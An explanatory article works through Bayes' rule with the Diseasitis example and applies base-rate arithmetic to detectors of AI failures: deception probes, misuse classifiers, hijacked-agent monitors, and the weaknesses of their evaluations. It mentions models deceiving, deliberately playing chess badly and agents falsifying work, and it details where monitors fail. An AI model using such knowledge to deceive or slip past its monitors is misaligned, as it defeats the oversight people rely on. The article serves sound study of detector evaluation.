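# Sensitivity, specificity and base rates in detecting AI failures

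## Sensitivity, specificity, base rates and the Diseasitis problem

Sensitivity and specificity are the two standard measures of how often a test gives the right result. Sensitivity is how often the test flags a case that has the condition, and specificity is how often it leaves a case without the condition unflagged. Doctors use them for blood tests and X-rays, and engineers use them for spam filters and detectors of misbehaviour in AI systems. The probability that a flagged case has the condition depends on both measures and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases tested.

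A test that catches 90% of sick people can be wrong about most of the people it flags, even if it performs exactly as advertised. The 90% applies only to people who are sick. If healthy people far outnumber them, even a modest error rate among the healthy can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

### The two-by-two table

Every case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it has the condition and whether the test flags it. Below, a "positive case" means a case that has the condition, whether or not the test flags it.

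| | Positive case (has the condition) | Negative case (lacks the condition) |
|---|---|---|
| **Test flags it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Test does not flag it** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The basic measures are all ratios of these cells. Medicine and machine learning often have different names for the same ratio.

| Measure | Calculation | Other names |
|---|---|---|
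| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Recall or true-positive rate, in machine learning |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | True-negative rate |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | One minus specificity |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cases | Prevalence, in medicine |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Positive predictive value, in medicine |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all cases | |

Sensitivity depends only on the left-hand column of the two-by-two table, and specificity and the false-positive rate depend only on the right-hand column. Making one column larger than the other therefore leaves all three unchanged. Precision depends on the top row, which includes cells from both columns, so it changes when their relative sizes change.

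Sensitivity or specificity alone is little help in judging how good a test is. A test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and one that flags nobody has the reverse. Many tests produce a score and flag every case above some threshold. Lowering the threshold usually catches more positive cases but also causes more false alarms.

### Diseasitis by counting

Diseasitis is an invented illness and the central example in a guide to Bayes' rule on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Eliezer Yudkowsky published a page on solving the Diseasitis problem with odds in February 2016, and Nate Soares published one on solving it with counts that July. Both were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Yudkowsky and others also wrote a condensed version, which the discussion forum LessWrong now hosts and which was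 last edited in August 2025.

Arbital's *Diseasitis* describes a nurse who screens students for an illness called Diseasitis, using a colour-changing tongue depressor. Earlier studies suggest that around 20% of the students have the illness. The tongue depressor turns black for 90% of students with Diseasitis and 30% of students without it. If a student turns the tongue depressor black, what is the probability that the student has Diseasitis?

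In *Frequency diagrams*, Soares (2016) imagines 100 students, of whom 20 are sick and 80 are healthy. The strip turns black for 90% of the sick students, giving 18 true positives, and for 30% of the healthy students, giving 24 false positives. Of the 42 students with black strips, 18 are sick, so a student with a black strip has an 18/42, or 3/7, chance of being sick (about 43%).

Of the 58 students whose strips stayed clear, two are sick, so a clear strip lowers the probability of Diseasitis from 20% to about 3.4%. A black strip raises it from 20% to 43%. A student with a black strip is still more likely to be healthy than sick, and Soares concludes that such a student needs further tests, perhaps more expensive ones.

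Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such a case. The strip gives the right result for 74 of 100 students (18 sick and 56 healthy), but a nurse who declared everyone healthy without testing would be right for 80 of them.

The 20% has to describe the people who take the test. A reader commenting on Soares's page pointed out that people who come to a clinic usually have symptoms or have been near someone ill, so the disease is more common among them than in the general population. If half of the nurse's visitors were sick, the same strip would turn black for 90 of every 100 sick students and 30 of every 100 healthy ones, so 75% of the students with a black strip would be sick. A laboratory study that recruited 100 sick and 100 healthy students would find the same figure. Such a study can measure sensitivity and specificity well, but its precision of 75% depends on the share of sick students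 it recruited and would not hold in a school where one student in five is ill.

### Diseasitis by odds

The quicker solution uses odds, which compare two quantities directly instead of dividing one by the total. With 20 sick students and 80 healthy ones, the prior odds of sickness, meaning the odds before the test, are 1:4. A sick student has a 90% chance of turning the strip black and a healthy one has a 30% chance, so the likelihood ratio of a black strip is 3:1. Multiplying 1:4 by 3:1 gives posterior odds of 3:4, meaning that among students with black strips, three are sick for every four who are healthy. The probability of sickness is therefore 3/7, again about 43%.

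The general statement is Bayes' rule in odds form:

**prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds**

The share of all students who are both sick and flagged is the share who are sick times the share of sick students the test flags (0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18). The share who are healthy and flagged is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. Dividing each by the share of all students flagged, 0.42, gives the probabilities that a flagged student is sick or healthy. The divisor cancels in their ratio, so the odds that a flagged student is sick are 0.18 : 0.24.

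*Waterfall diagrams and relative odds* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the same calculation with water instead of students. A red stream of 20 gallons a second and a blue stream of 80 gallons a second flow over a waterfall. 90% of the red water and 30% of the blue reaches a shared pool at the bottom, and the rest drains off to the side. Red water again makes up 3/7 of the pool. Doubling both streams doubles the amount of water in the pool, and halving the fractions that get through, to 45% of the red and 15% of the blue, halves it. Neither change affects the proportion of red.

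So a strip that turned black for 45% of sick students and 15% of healthy ones would give the same 43% chance of sickness after a black result. It would be worse in another respect, because it would miss 55% of the sick students. But once a strip has turned black, only the ratio of the two flag rates, not their size, affects how likely the nurse should think it is that the student is sick.

Yudkowsky's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives a second puzzle with the same likelihood ratio. Ten per cent of widgets are bad, and 12% of bad widgets and 4% of good ones emit sparks. The prior odds are 1:9 and the likelihood ratio is 3:1, so the posterior odds are 3:9, or a 25% chance that a sparking widget is bad. Sparks are as strong evidence as a black strip, but the posterior probability is lower because the prior was lower.

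The strip stays clear for 10% of sick students and 70% of healthy ones, so a clear strip has a likelihood ratio of 1:7. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:4 by this ratio gives odds of 1:28 that a student with a clear strip is sick. That is a probability of 1 in 29, the same result as the counting method.

The odds form also makes it easy to add evidence. If a different test with a likelihood ratio of 3 also came back positive, the odds would go from 3:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. This assumes that the two tests err independently. If something harmless in a healthy student's saliva turns strips black, a second strip will probably turn black for the same reason, and a nurse who multiplies by 3 again would be counting the same evidence twice.

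### How people misjudge these problems

The most common confusion is between two similar-sounding percentages, the share of healthy people a test flags and the share of flagged people who are healthy. In the Diseasitis problem, the test flags 24 of the 80 healthy students, a false-positive rate of 30%. It flags 42 students in total, so 57% of the flagged students are healthy, which is one minus the precision. A phrase such as "the test is wrong 30% of the time" could mean either percentage, and readers will often assume the wrong one.

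Trained professionals make this kind of mistake too. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, a chapter that the Arbital guide cites, examined how physicians interpret mammograms, the X-ray test for breast cancer. In the version of the problem that later researchers adapted from Eddy, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test flags 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is therefore 7.8%. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. That is close to the sensitivity, as if the physicians had read "80% of women with cancer test positive" as "80% of women who test positive have cancer".

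The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has called Eddy's survey informal, so the exact figure of 95 out of 100 should be treated with caution, but later work has found the same error. In *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer recounts that German doctors most often answered 90% to a similar question, with answers ranging from 1% to 90%. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes a more recent survey of 553 practitioners in eight US states. Attending physicians in that survey put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, when the published evidence supports 3% to 9%.

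Soares's page also seems to be wrong in citing Eddy's chapter for the claim that people reason better about "20 out of 100 students" than about "20% of students". By Gigerenzer's account, Eddy's remedy was to teach doctors Bayes' rule, and the finding about counts came from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in 1995. They gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the written reasoning were right. The students answered 16% of problems correctly when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as counts.

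Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the gap to the amount of arithmetic. Counts already reflect the base rate, so a person who has them needs only two, which for Diseasitis are 18 and 24. A person given percentages has to multiply by the base rate, and the written protocols show several mistakes. Some students multiplied the base rate by the sensitivity and stopped there, which would give 18% for Diseasitis. Others answered with the sensitivity itself, which would give 90%, or subtracted the false-positive rate from it, which would give 60%.

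Later studies agree that counts help, but differ on how much. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* solved 7% of problems with probabilities and 45% with counts. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found much lower averages, 4% and 24%, and is the starting point for *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). The Salzburg students may have done better because the researchers paid them and they spent over an hour on average on the first set of problems.

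Even with counts, most people in most studies fail. Weber and colleagues examined the failures and found that many participants had converted the counts back into percentages, presumably because school had taught them to calculate that way. Drawing the counts as a branching tree helps further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were correct with counts in a text and 60% with a tree. Teaching also helps, at least in the short run. Gigerenzer reports that 21% of 150 gynaecologists understood the mammogram problem before a one-hour lecture and 87% after it. In a recent review, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) treat counts as one aid among several and note that a consistent minority solves the percentage version without help.

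### When the illness is rare

One student in five is a high base rate. Serious AI failures may be far rarer among the cases a detector examines, so the table shows how the strip's 43% changes as Diseasitis becomes less common. It gives the probability that a flagged student is sick at three base rates, for the original strip and two improved ones.

| Base rate | Original strip (flags 90% of sick, 30% of healthy) | Perfect sensitivity (100%, 30%) | Low false-positive rate (90%, 0.3%) |
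|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 45% | 99% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 23% |

Counts help explain the bottom row. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100 out of 100,000 students are sick and 99,900 are healthy. The original strip turns black for 90 of the sick students and 29,970 of the healthy ones. A strip with perfect sensitivity would also find the other ten sick students, which matters a good deal to them, but it would barely change the share of flagged students who are sick, because there would still be 29,970 false positives. Cutting the false-positive rate from 30% to 0.3% reduces the false positives to about 300. Then 90 out of roughly 390 flagged students are sick, or 23%.

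With a 30% false-positive rate, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts the likelihood ratio only from 3 to 3.3, and sensitivity cannot go any higher. Lowering the false-positive rate can raise the ratio without limit. At 90% sensitivity and a 0.3% false-positive rate, the ratio is 300, and each further halving of the false-positive rate doubles it. With prior odds of 1:999, a flagged student is more likely sick than healthy only when the ratio exceeds 999, which at 90% sensitivity requires a false-positive rate below about 0.09%. As a rule of thumb, when a condition is rare, the false-positive rate has to be lower than the base rate before most alarms can be true.

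At a base rate of 0.1%, a black strip from the original test still triples the odds that a student is sick, just as it did when one student in five was sick. Treating the student as probably ill would be a bigger mistake than ignoring the result.

The calculation uses three numbers that the puzzle supplies: how common Diseasitis is, how often the tongue depressor turns black for sick patients, and how often it turns black for healthy ones. Outside a puzzle, somebody has to measure these numbers on cases whose true state is already known, and the measurements may not hold for the next group of cases. The puzzle is also simpler than some real detection problems because Diseasitis does not change to evade the test.

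## What an alarm means when failures are rare

The Diseasitis calculation amounts to a general formula for precision:

**precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)**

With the Diseasitis figures, that is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%.

### A deception probe and a million conversations

In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which tested a deception detector on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity (its "activations") rather than its text. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the probe works. Its training data are short factual statements, each paired with an instruction that encourages either honesty or deception.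 The method drops the last five words of each statement, takes the activations at one layer of the model for the last five remaining tokens (words or pieces of words), and trains a classifier to tell the honest condition from the deceptive one. In use, the probe scores every token of an answer and averages the scores. The threshold is set so that 1% of answers to ordinary, harmless instructions score above it.

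Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at that threshold. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. Both figures depend on knowing which answers were deceptive, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can label with confidence.

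Suppose, generously, that a probe catches 95% of deceptive conversations and flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive (nobody knows the real rate). A million conversations then include 100 deceptive ones and 999,900 honest ones. The probe flags 95 deceptive conversations and 9,999 honest ones, so its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%. With the corrected sensitivity of 73.2%, the probe would miss 27 deceptive conversations instead of five, but its precision would fall only slightly, to about 0.7%.

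For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to be slightly below the base rate, as with a rare illness:

**false-positive rate = base rate × sensitivity / (1 − base rate) = 0.0001 × 0.95 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.0095%**

A detector that good would raise one false alarm in about 10,500 honest conversations. The probe in the example raises 105.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in computer security. Its example is a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, the security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson concluded that detectors were limited more by their ability to suppress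 false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions. Several detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Detectors that read text instead of activations have the same problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested how well language models could detect hidden intentions, such as manipulation, in other models' output. GPT-4.1's precision was high when hidden intentions were common but collapsed when they were present in 5% of cases, which is still 500 times the base rate assumed above.

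### AUROC and the choice of threshold

Papers on detectors often summarise performance with a single number, the AUROC. This is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

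This definition doesn't include the base rate, so a detector has the same AUROC whether half of all conversations are deceptive or 1 in 10,000 is, although its precision may be 99% in the first case and under 1% in the second.

The AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. When failures are rare, only false-positive rates near 0.01% give tolerable precision, and the part of the curve below 0.01% is a ten-thousandth of its width. A detector that scores 1% of honest answers above every deceptive answer and the other 99% below them all has an AUROC of 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch even one deceptive answer also flags that 1% of honest ones, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the detector's precision can never exceed 1%.

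Real detectors can come close to this. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns in a conversation, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Halving the false-positive rate therefore eliminated two-thirds of the detections and lowered the likelihood ratio from about 28 to about 19. These ratios are rough, because the false-positive rate is measured per turn and the sensitivity per run, but they suggest that a stricter threshold can make an alarm weaker evidence.

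A threshold can also fail completely while the ranking stays good. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset, where it mostly scored lies higher than honest answers. But all 139 lies scored below the benchmark's threshold, so the probe flagged none of them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with detectors that rank well but produce mostly false alerts.

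### When a mostly false alarm is worth acting on

A detector with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful. An alarm from the probe has a likelihood ratio of 95, so it raises the odds of deception from 1:9,999 to about 1:105. Whether those odds are high enough depends on what someone plans to do in response to the alarm.

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *B* the harm that acting on a true alarm averts, less the cost of acting. On average, acting gains *p* × *B* and loses (1 − *p*) × *C*. The gain is larger when:

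**posterior odds = p / (1 − p) > C / B**

Doctors use the same rule to choose thresholds. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if lower. A 20% risk is odds of 1:4, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Suppose that reviewing a flagged conversation takes ten minutes and costs $10, and that catching a deceptive one prevents a $50,000 loss. The ratio of *C* to *B* is then 1:5,000. The posterior odds of 1:105 are well above that, so every alarm is worth reviewing, even though about 99% of them are false. Reviewing all 10,094 alarms would cost about $101,000 and find 95 deceptive conversations, at roughly $1,060 each. Without the probe, reviewers picking conversations at random would spend about $100,000 for each deceptive one they found, twice the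 loss prevented.

A harsher response needs better evidence. If the operator instead shut down every flagged conversation, and each wrongful shutdown cost $1,000 in lost work, the ratio would be about 1:50, and odds of 1:105 would be too low to justify shutdown. The sensible policy in this example is to review flagged conversations first and shut down only those with confirmed failures.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on careful reviewers. The 10,094 reviews would take about 1,700 hours, and a person who finds nothing wrong a hundred times in a row may stop looking carefully. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. If tired reviewers miss half of the true cases, the benefit of reviewing an alarm also halves. Reviewing would still be worthwhile in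 the example, but it might not be if the loss at stake were smaller.

Cooney and colleagues make a related distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. They consider it plausible that, with current methods, a detector with only a moderate signal could help as one of several tools in an audit. Using a detector to support a claim such as "this model does not have that goal, with 95% probability" requires much more, and they judge it well out of reach.

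Developers can also set the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is relative to the others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose thresholds to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. False alarms on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, had a weight of only 2 because the team considered an occasional mistake there acceptable.

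These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so a heavier weight on false positives doesn't mean that Google DeepMind cares more about annoyed users than about cyberattacks. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, weighting the false-positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate means treating one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

The team had earlier given misses a weight of 1, and changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. For the probe design they eventually selected, the change cut the share of short attack prompts missed from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from about 0.2% to 0.7%. Unlike in *AgentDecept*, the stricter setting (here, the earlier weight of 1) made each alarm stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 400 instead of 130.

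### Raising the base rate

Precision also improves if the detector examines a different set of cases. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) work through an example in which people use deepfakes to impersonate someone on a call, usually to steal money. The arithmetic is the same when the deceiver is an AI. They calculate how a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks would perform over 100,000 interactions.

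| Base rate of attacks | Legitimate interactions let through | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Starting from a base rate of 0.1%, cutting the false-positive rate tenfold improves precision about as much as raising the base rate tenfold. Raising the base rate may be much easier. Ho and colleagues suggest checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks are more concentrated. They also advise reporting precision for a range of base rates, since operators seldom know the true one.

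The same idea would apply to the deception probe. Suppose that 10,000 of the million conversations involve a high-stakes decision, and that these include half of the 100 deceptive conversations. Running the probe only on those 10,000 would produce about 48 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 32%. The other 50 deceptive conversations would go unchecked. The method helps only if failures are more common where the stakes are high. If deception were spread evenly, the smaller group would have the same base rate as the whole, and precision would stay at 0.9%.

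### Two-stage screening

A detector that takes little compute can itself select a group of cases with a higher base rate for a better detector to examine. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ works this way to detect misuse, specifically attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that monitors every exchange with the model and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, itself a fine-tuned language model. A weighted combination of the two scores determines the final decision. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

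The team ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting on 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran one large classifier on everything.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, which counts true and false alarms together. When misuse is rare, the false-positive rate can hardly be higher than the flag rate. If 100 of the million exchanges were misuse, then 400 to 500 of the 500 refusals were mistakes, and the false-positive rate was between 0.04% and 0.05%. It therefore does little harm that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines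 it as the share of all queries refused.

The flag rate can't be used to estimate sensitivity. It would be 0.05% whichever 500 exchanges the system refused, whether they included all 100 cases of misuse or none. Evidence about sensitivity has to come from known attacks. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system and found one high-risk vulnerability. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the share of real misuse that the system catches.

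Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a larger model. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model and consulted it for about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error rate than either detector alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

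As with a second Diseasitis strip, a second detector helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. The probe described earlier flags 95 deceptive conversations and 9,999 honest ones. If a second test with the same error rates is run on those conversations, and its errors are independent of the probe's, it flags 90 of the deceptive ones and 100 of the honest ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 47%, but the second test misses five deceptive conversations that the probe caught. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the probe, it flags all 10,094 conversations and precision stays at 0.9%.

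Even a small overlap between the two tests' false alarms greatly reduces precision. Suppose the second test always repeats a tenth of the probe's false alarms, perhaps because some honest conversations look deceptive to any detector, and errs independently on the rest. About 1,000 shared false alarms would remain, along with about 90 others, and precision would be under 8%.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate text classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, although all of them had trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, so a probe and a classifier seem to make the better pair. But the researchers measured the correlation on attempted attacks, so it mainly concerns whether the detectors miss the same attacks.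 Precision depends on whether they raise the same false alarms, and harmless chemistry questions could easily set off both.

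## Whether a detector's measured error rates hold in use

A precision figure is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. Their reliability depends on how accurate the test set's labels are and how closely the test cases resemble those the detector is later used on.

### Labels that may be wrong

Researchers measure a detector's error rates against ground truth, the labels they take as correct. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack ground truth for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Whether an answer fits that definition depends on the model's beliefs and goals, as well as on whether the answer is false.

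Smith and colleagues take one of their examples from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models stay honest under pressure. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was. MASK would label the answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues see three problems with treating such answers as strategic deception.

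The answer might be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a model can likewise learn to say something false in response to a cue. To test this, researchers would have to change the situation, perhaps by making the President openly sceptical, and see whether the model adapts.

Gemini may also have been writing fiction with no intention of fooling anyone, since its reply described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones generally answered no for most of them.

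A prompt can change what a model believes, and a false answer based on that belief is an honest mistake. Gemini almost always dropped its MASK persona when told to stop roleplaying. But when a prompt identified it as Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise.

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and judged them valuable but insufficient. In the White House example, researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deception, but they would still have to decide whether a line spoken in character counts as a falsehood. They could search the model's written reasoning for a plan to mislead the President. A stated plan is good evidence of deception, but they would label a model "honest" if it deceived without writing its plan down. Training the model to hold a known belief about the documents would help only if the training worked,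 and checking that raises the same questions about what the model believes.

Another option is to study agents doing more realistic work. Their actions may contradict their words, but their behavior often has more competing explanations. The last option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, but object that nobody could demonstrate it without confirmed examples of strategic deception to test on.

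Wrong labels distort the measured rates even if the detector is perfect. Suppose researchers test a perfect detector on 1,000 examples labelled honest, of which 20 are actually deceptive. The detector flags those 20, and the researchers record a false-positive rate of 2%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would expect about 0.5% of its alarms to be true, when all of them would be. Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. If a detector missed all 20 and flagged nothing else, the researchers would count the misses as correct and record a false-positive rate of zero.

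Confirming a false-positive rate of 0.01% would require fewer than one mislabelled case in 10,000 honest ones, and real datasets can have far more doubtful labels than that. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples of models lying or telling the truth. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with fuller information about each case, about 25% changed. They wrote that they found it difficult to trust even their best labels.

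### A different mix of cases

A test can have different error rates for different kinds of sick or healthy people. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is, and specificity on what other conditions the people without the disease have. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which measured accuracy differed by a factor of 14 depending on the patients studied, and was higher for those with symptoms.

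Detectors of hijacked AI agents have the same weakness. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The detector looks for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi and colleagues, October 2026) audits eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in each. None varied that share, and six did not test the detector on data from a second source.

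The researchers then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. One, which combined the tools an agent used with features such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 20 sessions in every 1,000 were hijacked, it would raise about 15 true alerts and 188 false ones, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

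Even at a fixed attack rate, the detector's precision depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. Some were "hard negatives", which are harder to tell from attacks.

| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

An evaluator could therefore triple the reported precision without touching the detector, the threshold or the attack rate.

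Unfamiliar tools worsened detection more. A small neural network that read the sequence of tool calls at first did better than the combined detector, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. When the researchers hid all the tool names, as if every tool were new, the network's AUROC fell to 0.674 and it flagged 74% of harmless sessions. A simpler detector that had never used tool names kept its AUROC of 0.830. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the network's false-positive rate at 7% or below, so this failure is at least partly fixable.

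On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. A text-based detector trained on AgentDojo reached 0.996, so the benchmark isn't too hard to learn. But that score may be weak evidence that the detector can recognise hijacking in general. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and in none of its harmless ones, so a detector can succeed by recognising the phrases.

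AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, performed better. It asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request, and it had not been trained on either benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only 9.6% under its standard decision rule. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo results may be too optimistic because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on that benchmark.

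Hopkins and colleagues found a similar pattern with lies. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the types of lie in their dataset. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but reached 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking a model without the extra training. How well the training carried over seemed to depend mostly on surface similarity between the lies. Training on one kind of lie about being unable to do something helped detect models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

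Some of that gap may come from the labels. If a model playing a press officer isn't really lying, a good lie detector should not flag its answers, but it would be scored as having missed lies. Still, larger models given only a prompt often did better than the trained detectors, much as AlignmentCheck did at detecting hijacked agents.

### Too few test cases

A detector that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise many in use. If its true false-positive rate is *f*, the probability of no false alarms in *n* independent honest cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *f* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. Observing no false alarms in *n* such cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*.

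The text-based detector in the hijacking study flagged none of AgentDrift's 825 harmless test sessions. By the 3/*n* rule, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.36%, and Abbasi and colleagues use a slightly more cautious limit of about 0.4%. At a 2% attack rate, its measured precision was 100%, but the true figure could be as low as 77%. If only 1 session in 10,000 were hijacked, precision could be as low as about 2%.

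Demonstrating a false-positive rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 honest cases with no false alarms, and few researchers can set aside that many. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, had about 300 examples for setting their lie detector's threshold. A threshold that produced no false alarms on those examples had a false-positive rate of about 0.1% on a much larger set. This is consistent with the earlier result, since finding no false alarms in 300 cases only rules out rates above about 1%. But a rate of 0.1% would matter a great deal if lies were rare.

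The rule also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. On AgentDojo, the text-based detector trained on AgentDrift flagged nothing, so it again raised no false alarms but missed all 2,294 hijacked sessions.

### An unknown base rate

Operators seldom know the base rate, but they can try to estimate it from the flag rate:

**flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate**

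Solving for the base rate gives:

**base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978, to estimate a base rate from the share of cases flagged and the detector's error rates. If a detector flags 1.2% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 95%, the estimated base rate depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

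| False-positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.42% |
| 1.0% | 0.21% |
| 1.2% | 0% |
| 1.4% | −0.21% |

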